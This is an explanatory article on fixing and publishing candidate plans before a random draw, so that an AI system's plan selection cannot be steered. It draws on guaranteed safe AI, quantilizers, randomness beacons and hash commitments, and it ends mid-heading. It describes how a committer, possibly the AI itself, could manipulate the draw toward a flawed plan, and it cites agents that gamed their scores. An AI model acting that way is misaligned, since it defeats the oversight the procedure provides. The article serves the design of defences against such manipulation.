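# Fixing and publishing the candidate plans before the random draw in AI plan selection

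## Why an AI system would draw lots among verified plans, and why the order of steps matters

A lottery among verified plans is a way to choose which of several plans an AI system will carry out. The system or the people who run it draft the plans, a program checks each one against written safety rules, and a random number determines which of the plans that passed is used. The lottery is meant to prevent anyone, including the AI system, from steering the final choice. It fails if anyone can still change the list of plans after learning the random number, so most of the practical work is fixing the list before then and leaving proof of when it was fixed.

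### Plans with a safety certificate

The checking half of the procedure comes from a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a program or procedure that uses the world model to work out what a plan would do, checks the result against the specification, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. In the strongest case, the certificate is a proof that the plan cannot violate the specification; in weaker cases, it puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation. No output reaches the outside world until the verifier has approved it, but the AI system that wrote the plan can remain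 a black box.

A hypothetical water utility has to schedule a year of maintenance, deciding which pumps to stop, which valves to replace, and when. Dalrymple and colleagues list water supply first among the critical infrastructure that the approach could protect. An AI system drafts the schedules. The world model is a hydraulic simulation of the pipe network that allows for uncertain demand. The safety specification sets a minimum water pressure at every customer's tap and limits for chlorine, and it forbids any interruption of supply to a hospital. Twenty plans pass verification, and the utility numbers them 1 to 20.

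Plan 7 is dangerous because it stops, in the same week, both of the pumping stations that feed an industrial district's fire hydrants. A reservoir covers ordinary demand, so pressure at the taps stays above the minimum, but a fire crew would find too little flow. The certificate for plan 7 is still correct, because the specification doesn't mention hydrants.

Certificates can mislead in two ways. The first is that the world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification over *n* steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a schedule of 365 daily steps and an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 69 per cent.

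The specification may also be incomplete, which is the problem with plan 7. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. By definition, any specification below Level 7 leaves something out. The utility's rules are around Level 3, which consists of hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express. Engineers routinely write such specifications for narrow control problems such as collision avoidance, but the work gets harder in more open settings.

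### Why not simply take the best plan?

All 20 plans meet the specification, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. The obvious way to choose is to score them. For example, the utility could rank the plans by cost and take the cheapest.

Precautions cost money, and verification checks only for those the specification requires. A plan that skips an unwritten precaution therefore passes and costs less. Plan 7 is cheap because one crew can service both pumping stations in a single visit. Ranking by cost moves such plans towards the top, even though no person or machine looked for a way around the rules.

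This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable when the system following it plans well. They also require that a plan be able, at least in principle, to satisfy the specification completely, because a system that has fully met its target gains nothing by optimizing further. Choosing the highest-scoring plan among those that pass reintroduces that further optimization.

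Suppose that 5 per cent of the plans an AI system can write and get past the verifier have a hidden flaw and, as a worst case, that every flawed plan scores better than every sound one. The top scorer out of *n* such plans is then flawed with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 per cent for 20 plans and more than 99 per cent for 100. A random pick is flawed 5 per cent of the time however many plans there are, so searching through more options increases only the risk of choosing the top scorer. If flaws had no bearing on the score, the two methods would be equally risky.

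*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a heap of apples. If the heap is large and one apple is rotten, a random pick is very probably fine, while a picker who optimises as hard as possible may end up with the rotten one. Real systems behave this way too. A software agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Carey (2019) includes this among several cases in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*

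### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised the idea of picking at random among good options. Her rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, defines an agent called a *quantilizer*. It needs a score for actions, a fraction *q* between 0 and 1, and a *base distribution*, which is a source of actions whose average behaviour people would accept, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. The quantilizer sorts the actions by score, keeps the best ones until they make up a share *q* of the base distribution, and draws one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. It imitates the base distribution when *q* = 1 and turns into a maximiser as *q* shrinks towards 0.

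The attraction is a guarantee that holds without any knowledge of what the score has missed. Write D(a) for the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the lower-scoring actions and rescaling the rest can multiply an action's probability by 1/q at most, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any hidden cost that is never negative. Then

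$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

The expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base. An agent that draws from the top 10 per cent has at most 10 times the base's expected cost, and one that draws from the top 1 per cent has at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better.

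The water utility fits this pattern if its 20 plans are the cheapest twentieth of 400 verified plans, all of them variations on schedules that its engineers have used before. A uniform random pick from all 400 would select plan 7 with probability 0.25 per cent. A draw from the cheapest 20 selects it with probability 5 per cent, which is exactly 20 times as likely and the maximum under the bound for *q* = 0.05. Always taking the cheapest plan would select plan 7 every time.

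The argument depends on the base distribution. If the AI system wrote all 400 plans to suit itself, nobody knows the base risk, so a limit of "at most 20 times the base risk" offers little reassurance. The 5 per cent figure is correct only if one plan in the 20 is bad, and near-duplicates of plan 7 elsewhere in the list would raise it. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the difficulty is that risk accumulates with each draw. A utility that draws from a list like this every year for ten years has a 40 per cent chance of carrying out a flawed plan at least once.

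The experimental evidence is mixed. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks (a car in a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball table) in which the agent's score differed from the real aim. The maximising agents all earned high scores but did badly at the real task. For example, the hopper's score rewarded leaning forward, so it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. They improved substantially on plain imitation of human players only for the hopper, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. For the utility, these results are decent evidence against taking the top-scoring plan, but rather weak evidence for ranking the plans before the draw.

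*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues against limiting the amount of optimisation, because doing so restricts all of an agent's planning and execution and reduces performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure. The objection has less force against a lottery at the last step, since the planner can search without restriction beforehand. If the 20 plans cost between £4.0 million and £4.4 million, evenly spread, the draw costs the utility £0.2 million more on average than always taking the cheapest. But a planner that optimises freely while it writes the list can fill the list with bad plans, and a draw at the end cannot remove them.

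One practical advantage of a lottery over a written list is that nobody has to train the model to choose at random, as they would with a quantilizing agent. How to train an AI model to quantilize is an open problem, as a participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter remarked. With a list, the draw takes place outside the model, where other people can watch it.

### What exists in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme, Safeguarded AI, to build the modelling and verification machinery. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper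 has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to general verification tools, and it now starts with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency moved the money because the pace of frontier AI made a broader toolkit a better investment than specialised AI systems to use it. The programme ends in late 2027.

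Verified planning is still a research goal. Ammann mentions planning tools whose recommendations carry checkable guarantees, and lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications. She also expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The flaw in plan 7 is in its specification or the assumptions around it.

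Neither Ammann's thesis nor the main text of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a draw among the plans that pass verification. The lottery combines ideas from several fields. The certificates come from guaranteed safe AI, and the reason to randomise comes from quantilizers. The rules about the order of steps come from people who have had to convince sceptical outsiders that a draw was fair, including organisers of public lotteries, auditors of elections and datasets, and bodies that choose committees by lot.

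### The sequence

The numbered list of verified plans is the *candidate set*. The party that fixes the list is the *committer*, which may be the AI system, its operator or both together. Anyone who must decide whether to accept the result is a *relying party*. In this case, that could be a regulator or the fire service.

The *seed* is the random value from which a formula computes the choice. A *beacon* is a public service that issues fresh random values on a known schedule, so the utility can announce on Monday that it will use the value due at noon on Friday. A *hash* is a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and any change to the file yields, for practical purposes, a different string. A *commitment* is a short published value, usually the output of a hash, that ties the committer to one exact candidate set without revealing it. The utility has good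 reason to keep the set secret, since a timetable of pump stoppages would be useful to a saboteur.

The procedure then runs as follows.

1. The verifier checks every plan. Those that fail drop out now, while nobody knows which plan a rejection would help.
2. The committer freezes the candidate set: the 20 plans, their numbers, and the formula that will turn the seed into a number from 1 to 20. After the *freeze* nothing on the list may change.
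3. The committer publishes the list, or a commitment to it, and names the beacon value that will serve as the seed.
4. The beacon issues the seed, which nobody could have predicted or influenced and which anybody can look up afterwards.
5. The committer computes the choice.
6. Relying parties check it. They repeat the calculation, compare the list with the commitment, and confirm that publication came before the seed.

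Suppose the formula is to divide the seed by 20, take the remainder and add 1. If the beacon issues the seed 91,352, the remainder is 12, so the utility carries out plan 13. Before the draw, each plan, including plan 7, had a 5 per cent chance of being chosen.

If the seed comes before the freeze, the committer can see 91,352, work out that position 13 will win, and swap the numbers of plans 7 and 13 before freezing and publishing the list. The formula still gives 13, all 20 plans still carry valid certificates, the list matches its commitment, and a regulator who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. Yet the chance that the dangerous plan wins has gone from 5 per cent to whatever the committer chooses. A regulator can detect the swap only by checking whether the list was published before the seed, and one who skips that check will accept the result as a fair draw.

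The committer may mean no harm. A manager who knows nothing about the hydrants and just likes the cheapest plan would make the same swap. The utility would again be picking the top-scoring plan, and the draw would have no effect. An AI system that can read the seed before numbering the plans can also control the result, whatever its reasons for preferring plan 7.

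## What the seed must satisfy: unpredictability, unbiasability and public verifiability

The water utility's draw relied on three properties of the seed 91,352. Nobody knew the number when the utility froze its list, nobody could push it towards a value they preferred, and a regulator could look it up afterwards and repeat the calculation. Cryptographers call these unpredictability, unbiasability and public verifiability, and a source of random numbers can have two of them without the third.

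These terms come from research on randomness beacons. Michael Rabin first described an ideal beacon, whose values no party can predict or manipulate. No ideal beacon exists, so researchers have designed many approximations. Three "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) surveys compare them: Raikwar and Gligoroski (2022); Choi, Manoj and Bonneau (2023); and Kavousi, Wang and Jovanovic (2023).

### The definitions

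Unpredictability limits what anyone can know in advance. In the definition that Raikwar and Gligoroski give, an attacker has every value that the beacon has issued so far and its current state, and must still have only a negligible chance of naming a value two or more rounds ahead. Choi and colleagues ask for more, because partial knowledge can also help an attacker. Suppose the seed has ℓ bits, and the attacker names a set Y of values that the seed might take. Unpredictability then requires

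$$\Pr[\text{seed} \in Y] \;\le\; \frac{|Y|}{2^{\ell}} + \text{a negligible amount}$$

Knowing only that the seed will be even is enough to break this rule. The utility's formula adds 1 to the remainder, so an even seed always leads to an odd position. Each plan in an odd position then has a 10 per cent chance of being drawn instead of 5, and a committer who knows this in advance can put the plans it prefers in those positions.

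Unpredictability also needs a deadline. *Betting on Blockchain Consensus with Fantômette* (Azouvi, McCorry and Meiklejohn, 2018) defines it as holding "prior to some step barrier", after which knowledge of the value no longer matters. In a lottery among plans, the barrier is the moment the list is frozen or, more strictly, the moment from which a trusted timestamp proves that the list existed. Until then, the seed must be unknown to the committer and to anyone who might reveal it to them, including the beacon's staff.

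Unbiasability means, according to Kavousi and colleagues, that an attacker cannot influence an output to its own advantage. Choi and colleagues turn this into a test. The attacker plans a strategy, takes control of some of the computers that run the beacon, and interferes with one round. The same round also runs without interference. A judge who knows the strategy receives one of the two outputs and has to say which run produced it. If the judge can do no better than guess, the interference had no useful effect. The test also detects an attacker who steers the output towards a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can recognise.

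Any such guarantee holds only if the fraction of dishonest participants stays within a limit, which Azouvi and colleagues include in the definition. Unbiasability must hold until the seed is final, which happens after the freeze. It must also hold against anyone who can contribute to, delay or suppress the seed, even if they had no part in writing the list.

Raikwar and Gligoroski define public verifiability as requiring a public procedure that lets people who took no part in producing the value check it against an accompanying proof. In a lottery among plans, relying parties also need to confirm that the committee used this value and computed the choice correctly. These checks must remain possible for as long as anyone may dispute the result.

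### Sources that meet only some of the requirements

Suppose the utility announces that its seed will be the 1,001st to 1,005th decimal digits of pi. Nobody can change those digits and anyone can calculate them, but the committer can look them up before numbering the plans and put plan 7 in the winning position. Working systems can have a milder form of this weakness. Choi and colleagues describe RandRunner, a beacon that computes each value from the previous one by a fixed rule. Once it is running, even the strongest attacker cannot bias its output and can predict it only some way ahead.

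Whether the digits of pi count as unbiasable depends on the definition. They pass the test that Choi and colleagues propose, because they are the same with and without interference. They fail the definition that Azouvi and colleagues use, which requires the output to be statistically close to a uniformly random string. They also fail the definition in Raikwar and Gligoroski, who count a beacon as biased if anyone can predict a single bit of the next value much better than by guessing. Choi observes in a doctoral dissertation that researchers had typically considered these properties only in specific settings, which may explain why the definitions differ. For a lottery, it is more useful to treat prediction and interference separately, because they require different defences.

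The reverse case, a seed that nobody can predict but somebody can bias, arises when several parties produce it together. Suppose the utility, the regulator and the fire service each choose a number from 0 to 19 and announce their numbers simultaneously. They add the numbers and put the total through the utility's formula. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random. In practice, though, messages take time to arrive, so one party can wait until it has seen the other two numbers and then choose its own to get the result it wants.

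The usual fix is *commit-reveal*. Each party publishes a commitment to its number, and nobody opens a commitment until all of them are in, so no party can change its number after seeing the others. But the party that opens last can work out the total before anyone else and then refuse to open. Kavousi and colleagues therefore regard commit-reveal as biasable, though unpredictable in the strongest sense if one contribution is honest.

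A manager who rolls a fair 20-sided die alone in an office produces a number that nobody predicted or influenced, but the regulator cannot verify this. A long record of past rolls wouldn't help, because statistical tests cannot show that a number was unknown beforehand. Choi and colleagues describe a dishonest beacon that encrypts a counter (1, 2, 3...) with a secret key. Its output looks random to everyone without the key, but the key holder can calculate every future value. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (Amer, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder version, in which an attacker replaces a random number generator with a memory stick full of random bits sampled earlier. A digital signature on each roll would prove who issued the number, but not that the manager rolled it after the freeze.

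Unpredictability and unbiasability are not fully independent. Choi and colleagues point out that a beacon nobody can predict right up to publication must also be unbiasable, because anyone able to bias the value would know something about it. Commit-reveal is consistent with this, since the last party to open knows the total shortly before publication. In a lottery, a seed can meet the unpredictability requirement and still be biasable, because it has to be unpredictable only until the freeze, and the opportunity to bias it may come days later.

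### What fixing the list achieves

Suppose the committer fixes *n* plans while the seed is still unknown, and the formula gives each position the same chance of winning. Let B be any group of *b* plans on the list, and let W be the winning position. Since the committer assigned positions without any knowledge of the seed, the places that the plans in B occupy have no connection with W, and

$$\Pr[W \text{ falls in } B] \;=\; \sum_{i \in B} \frac{1}{n} \;=\; \frac{b}{n}$$

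Plan 7 alone has a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn. If three of the 20 plans had a hidden flaw, the draw would pick a flawed plan with probability 15 per cent. The result holds even if nobody knows which plans belong to B, so it covers flaws that neither the verifier nor the regulator has thought of. It also holds however the committer ordered the list, and for whatever reason. The formula restates the inequality for unpredictability, with Y as the set of seeds that lead to a plan in B.

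The calculation requires the seed to be unknown at the freeze and uniform when it arrives. Fixing the list early relies on the first condition but does not make the seed uniform. Suppose the utility freezes its list on Monday, and on Friday an insider at the beacon replaces 91,352 with 91,346. The remainder is now 6, so plan 7 wins. The list still matches its commitment, the timestamp is genuine, and the arithmetic is right, so only an unbiasable source can prevent this manipulation.

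Public verifiability gives everyone else a reason to believe the odds, though it doesn't change them for an honest committer. Without it, the committer could compute the choice from a number other than the seed, and others would have to take the figure of 5 per cent on trust.

### How much the last party to reveal can gain

The utility, the regulator and the fire service from the earlier example have each published a commitment to a secret number. Once the commitments are opened, the parties hash the numbers together to make the seed. Under a rule fixed in advance, if one party fails to open its commitment by the deadline, the others' numbers decide the draw. The utility opens last, and its manager wants plan 7, the cheapest.

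The manager can now compute two seeds, one that includes the utility's number and one that leaves it out. Each leads to plan 7 with probability 5 per cent. The chance that neither does is 0.95², or 90.25 per cent, so the manager can obtain plan 7 with probability

$$1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$$

This nearly doubles the chance of the dangerous plan, even though the committer fixed the list in time and nobody predicted anything before the freeze. If the parties added their numbers instead of hashing them, the chance would be exactly 10 per cent, because a manager who commits to any number except 0 knows that the two totals will differ and so wastes no opportunity on a repeated result.

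Collusion makes the attack much stronger. Two partners who open last can choose among four seeds by opening both numbers, either one, or neither, which raises their chance of success to 18.5 per cent. Three can choose among eight seeds, which raises it to 33.7 per cent. The other parties cannot easily accuse them of cheating because, as Choi and colleagues note, a refusal to open looks the same as an honest computer going offline. A committer who can repeat the whole draw and keep the better result gains in the same way.

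One proposed defence is to randomise who reveals last. In *Commit-Reveal²*, Lee and Gee (2025) have each participant hash its secret twice and publish the outer hash as a commitment. The participants then disclose the inner hashes, which are used to calculate the order in which they must reveal their secrets. With three parties and a truly random order, the manager would be last one time in three, and the chance of getting plan 7 would drop from 9.75 to about 6.6 per cent. The last participant can still choose whether to reveal their secret, and Lee and Gee leave rigorous security proofs to future work.

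A delay function can stop the last contributor from steering the seed. It takes a known minimum time to compute, even on many processors at once, but anyone can check the result quickly. Choi and colleagues describe a protocol in which the parties publish their numbers openly during a fixed window, and someone then runs the combined numbers through the delay function to obtain the seed. If the window is ten minutes and the function takes an hour, the last contributor cannot find out in time what effect a number will have. The seed is safe even if only one party is honest. However, someone must carry out the slow calculation, and the protection depends on nobody having much faster hardware than expected.

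Alternatively, the parties can use commitments that others can force open after a delay, so that refusing to open one no longer changes the seed. A party that refuses still learns the result early, while everyone else waits for the calculation that forces the commitment open. The utility should therefore complete the freeze before the first number is opened, so that this early knowledge cannot affect the choice.

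Organisers can also take a deposit from each party and keep it if the party fails to open. This deters only those who would gain less than the deposit by not opening. The utility's most expensive plan costs £0.4 million more than its cheapest, so the cost difference alone would require a deposit above that amount. A party whose computer failed at the wrong moment would also lose its deposit.

### Why the last source should carry much of the entropy

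The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, draws ten voting members of its nominations committee from a pool of volunteers every year. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), usually known as RFC 3797, sets out a procedure for the draw. The organiser combines several public sources, such as the results of named lotteries, into a single seed. The organiser must not use any source that a reasonable person would think the organisation could control. By the same rule, the utility could not use readings from its own water meters.

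The results usually arrive on different days, and Eastlake advises that the last one to arrive should supply a substantial amount of the *entropy*, a measure of how much remains unknown. When all results are equally likely, the entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible results, so a coin toss has 1 bit and a roll of a 20-sided die has about 4.3.

Suppose the utility combines three lottery results from early in the week with the number of shares traded in a small company by Friday evening. Each lottery has millions of possible results, but by Friday everyone knows them. A trader who can nudge the final share count to any of five values can calculate which plan would win under each. The probability that at least one of the five leads to plan 7 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 per cent. The trader is in the same position as the last party to open in commit-reveal, but with five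 seeds to choose from instead of two.

If the last source of randomness is a large public lottery, every outcome remains possible until the numbers are drawn, so an attacker gains nothing by tampering with an earlier source. The lottery must also be hard to rig, because an attacker who could set its numbers would have complete control, however many results were possible. Eastlake therefore recommends a last source that is both strong and unbiased, and prefers government-run lotteries because they are run with great care. Anyone who did rig one would almost certainly be trying to win the prize money rather than influence the selection.

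Choosing one plan from 20 takes only 4.3 bits of entropy, but a seed with so little would still be risky. *A Verifiable Random Selection Process* (Thomson, 2023), a proposed alternative to RFC 3797, explains that an attacker can compute the outcome for every possible seed in advance and then choose the options, or their labels, to improve the odds. For example, if the seed has 16 equally likely values and the formula hashes it before taking the remainder, the 16 seeds cannot cover 20 positions evenly, and three of them might lead to position 4. The committer could then place plan 7 there before the freeze, giving it a chance of 3 in 16, or about 19 per cent, without predicting the seed.

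The unevenness is tiny when there are many possible seeds. In a draft successor to RFC 3797, Eastlake (2024) estimates that the five regular numbers in the US Powerball lottery provide about 24 bits (more than ten million combinations) and that a four-digit daily draw provides a little over 13 bits.

### An output that arrives on time and has one value

Choi and colleagues treat the beacon's availability, which they call liveness, as a consequence of unbiasability, because an honest beacon always produces a value and an attacker who can prevent one has changed the outcome. Someone who could take the beacon offline after seeing an unwelcome seed could veto the draw.

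Sources can also fail for ordinary reasons, which limits how many an organiser should combine. If each source has a 2 per cent chance of a delay or cancellation, at least one of four will fail about 8 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten about 18 per cent. Eastlake recommended three or four sources in 2004 and considered ten too many. The 2024 draft advises against using more than five. Under both versions, the organiser should specify beforehand what will happen if a source is late, early or cancelled.

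The output must also be unique, meaning that everyone who follows the published instructions arrives at the same number. Eastlake reports that stock prices and trading volumes have caused particular trouble here. For example, an exchange that used to publish volumes in thousands of shares may switch to hundreds, leaving it unclear whether to round the figure. By then it is generally too late to name new sources, so the organiser has to pick a reasonable reading and hope that others trust the choice. An organiser who can see the winner under both readings has two seeds to choose from, which can again raise the chance of a preferred result from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent.

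### Sources available in 2025 and 2026

The IETF still uses public lotteries as seed sources. *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) allowed challenges to the list until 7 July and scheduled the selection for 10 July. After people on the IETF's mailing lists commented on the timing of the seed sources, Overeinder (2025), in *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*, moved them all to after the challenge period. The committee's chair used one lottery on 8 July and three on 9 July, so nobody could see a result and then use a challenge to alter the list.

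The 2026 arrangement was a little looser because one of the four sources was a Powerball draw on 8 July, the date that *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (Mishra, 2026) gave for publishing the final list. The other three draws were on 10 and 11 July, so the seed was still unknown when the list appeared. The last was a New Zealand lottery draw of seven numbers, in keeping with Eastlake's advice. *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (Mishra, 2026) then published the hash values, the divisors and the resulting positions, and challenges were accepted until 22 July. An outsider could repeat the calculation from these and the lottery results, but could not check that the lottery machines were fair.

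Lotteries take days, which is too long for some plans. The League of Entropy, a consortium that runs a shared beacon, was issuing a value every 30 seconds when Kavousi and colleagues described it. Its members hold shares of a secret key and use them to jointly compute each value from the round number, and anyone can verify the result. Because the round numbers are known, a group of members large enough to produce the next value could also compute later ones in advance. The utility would have to trust that no such group was colluding with the committer.

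Quantum computers can be used to check that a value is new. In the protocols that Amer and colleagues review, a verifier sends unpredictable challenges to a quantum computer and tests the answers, which must arrive within a time limit. Under certain assumptions about which calculations are hard, answers that pass must contain fresh randomness, even if the verifier doesn't trust the machine. A memory stick full of old bits would fail this test. Several relying parties can also generate the challenges jointly, so that no single party can conspire with the machine's operator to deceive the rest. Researchers have carried out one such protocol over the internet with a trapped-ion quantum computer, but checking the answers took classical supercomputers. A fire service could look up a lottery result in a newspaper, but it could not repeat this check itself.

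## Fixing the candidate set: what is committed and what makes it binding

When the utility's seed gives position 13, relying parties need to know exactly which plan that is. The commitment therefore has to cover everything that affects which plan wins or whether the winner counts as safe.

### What goes into the commitment

| Item | What the committer could do after the draw without it |
|---|---|
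| Every plan in full | Replace or fill in details of the winning plan |
| Each plan's number | Move a favoured plan to the winning position |
| Each plan's weight | Change the weights so that the seed leads elsewhere |
| Each plan's certificate | Attach one from a later check, or deny that the winner had one |
| Versions of the verifier, safety specification and world model | Check the winner again with another version and reject it |
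| The rule for the draw | Pick a formula that gives the preferred number |
| The named future seed | Choose among several beacon values |
| Rules for contingencies | Decide whether a late or corrected value counts, knowing its effect |
| An identifier for the draw | Pass the commitment off as belonging to another draw |

A plan's *weight* is the number of entries it has in the draw. Each of the utility's 20 plans has one entry, so 91,352 leads to plan 13. If the commitment didn't record the weights, the utility could claim afterwards that plan 1 had a weight of 3. The list would then have 22 entries, and dividing 91,352 by 22 would leave a remainder of 8, which selects the ninth entry, plan 7. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (Silva, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for assigning judges to court cases that lets weights be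 recorded either by repeating a candidate's name in the list or by pairing each name with a probability.

The versions matter because software changes under pressure. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law article on proving that automated decisions follow announced rules, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) give the example of American voting machines. Many jurisdictions require certified software, yet polling places have often run newer, uncertified versions because officials wanted bug fixes or extra features. In a lottery, a bug fix to the verifier after the seed would give the utility a respectable reason to throw out plan 13. A hash of each program and specification in the commitment shows which versions issued the certificates.

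A plan is complete only if it leaves no important decision for later. If a schedule says that a pump will stop "in a week to be agreed", the utility can wait until after the draw to choose the week. A plan that relies on a link to a web page has the same problem, because the utility can change the page.

An extreme case is a list that contains only numbers. Every year the US State Department runs a lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas. Applicants don't want their names published, so the department could give each one an opaque record number and draw among the numbers. Kroll and colleagues point out that the operators could then wait for the draw and assign the winning numbers to people they wanted to favour, or add numbers that belonged to no applicant. The utility could do the same if it announced only that it had "plans 1 to 20". If the draw picked 13, it could then give that number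 to the dangerous schedule. File names and database keys have the same weakness, so the list needs to pair each number with a value calculated from the plan's contents.

### Binding and hiding

Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the document from outside or swap it unnoticed. Cryptographers call these properties hiding and binding.

Suppose the committer publishes C = H(s ‖ m), where H is a hash function, m is the message, s is a random value called a *salt*, and ‖ means joining two strings. The commitment is *binding* if no feasible computation can find two different messages m and m′, with salts s and s′, such that

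$$H(s \,\|\, m) = H(s' \,\|\, m')$$

A commitment scheme is *hiding* if an attacker who chooses two messages and then receives a commitment to one of them can do no better than guess which one it contains.

An unsalted hash can be binding without hiding anything. Suppose a saboteur has last year's schedule and knows that the new one differs only in which two of 12 pumping stations stop together, and in which week. With 66 pairs of stations and 52 weeks, there are 3,432 possible schedules. A laptop can hash all of them in under a second and see which one matches. If the hash included a secret 32-byte salt, the saboteur would also have to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

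*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) makes explicit that binding requires a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output, while hiding requires secret, unpredictable salts. A utility with a faulty random number generator might therefore leak its plans, but it still couldn't change them.

### Building the commitment

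Karamuk and colleagues designed their protocol, NoCherry, for auditors who want to inspect a random sample of a private dataset, such as an unpublished AI benchmark. The data holder commits to the whole dataset, and a beacon then determines which items the holder must reveal. The utility could adapt this commitment to its list of plans as follows.

1. It puts each plan and its certificate into a file and hashes the file with SHA-256, a standard function with a 256-bit output. The result for plan *i* is hᵢ.
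2. It generates a new 32-byte salt sᵢ for each plan and calculates

$$c_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{tag} \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, h_i)$$

   The tag is a fixed label that prevents confusion with hashes made for other purposes.

3. It writes a manifest containing c₁ to c₂₀ in order, the number of plans, and their weights. The manifest also contains the hashes of the verifier, specification and world model, the rule for the draw, the name and round of the beacon, the contingency rules, the identifier for the draw, and the utility's public key.
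4. It signs the manifest and hashes the signed text. This last hash is the commitment.
5. It publishes the commitment, usually together with the manifest, and stores the plans and salts safely.

To open plan 13, the utility releases the plan file and its salt. Anyone can then hash the file, calculate c₁₃, check that it is the thirteenth entry in the manifest, and check the manifest against the commitment.

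Each plan needs its own salt. If all 20 plans shared one, opening the winner would reveal that salt, and a saboteur could go back to guessing the other 19. The NoCherry software derives all the salts from a single secret, so the committer has only one value to keep. If the utility loses that value, it can no longer open any of the plans.

The checks work only if everyone hashes the same bytes. If the utility's manifest gives a weight as 4.50 and the regulator's software saves it as 4.5, the hashes will differ and an honest utility will appear to have cheated. A *canonical encoding* is a rule that always turns the same content into the same bytes. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON, a common text format for structured data. Its rules remove the spaces between elements, sort named fields, write every number in one standard way, and encode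 the text as UTF-8. They keep lists in their original order, which is essential here because a plan's position decides whether it wins.

Some JCS rules can cause problems for a committer. JCS rounds numbers to the precision that most software uses, so 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333, and Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing longer numbers as text. It also leaves accented letters unchanged. Unicode has two ways to store "é" that look the same on screen, and a program that converts one into the other will change the hash. JCS forbids two fields with the same name in one object. If a file had two start dates, one program might read the first and another the second, and a single hash would cover two schedules.

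An ambiguous encoding can break binding even if the hash function is perfect. If the utility wrote plan numbers and weights with nothing between them, plan 1 with weight 12 and plan 11 with weight 2 would both become "112". NoCherry's specification avoids this by giving every integer a fixed width, and it includes test cases for checking that independently written programs produce identical bytes.

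### Long lists and Merkle roots

A manifest grows with the number of plans. NoCherry's commitments take about 67 bytes per item, which is 1.3 kilobytes for 20 plans but 6.7 megabytes for 100,000. A *Merkle tree* reduces the list to a single hash, the *root*, by hashing the entries and then repeatedly combining the results in pairs. The definition that Laurie gives in *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)* starts with a list of one entry:

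$$\text{MTH}(\{d_0\}) = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, d_0)$$

For a list D of *n* entries, where *n* is greater than 1, let *k* be the largest power of two smaller than *n*. Then

$$\text{MTH}(D) = H\big(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, \text{MTH}(D[0{:}k]) \,\|\, \text{MTH}(D[k{:}n])\big)$$

For 20 plans, *k* is 16, so the first 16 form one branch and the last four form the other. To prove that plan 13 is on the list, the utility supplies five neighbouring hashes, one for each level, and a relying party combines them to recalculate the root. With 100,000 plans, 17 hashes are enough. The manifest should state how many plans there are, because nobody can tell this from the root.

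The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from combined hashes. Without them, a list of two entries would have the same root as a list whose only entry was those two entries' hashes joined together. A list of 20 plans hardly needs a tree. Karamuk and colleagues leave a Merkle version of NoCherry to future work.

### Twelve predictions with one hash

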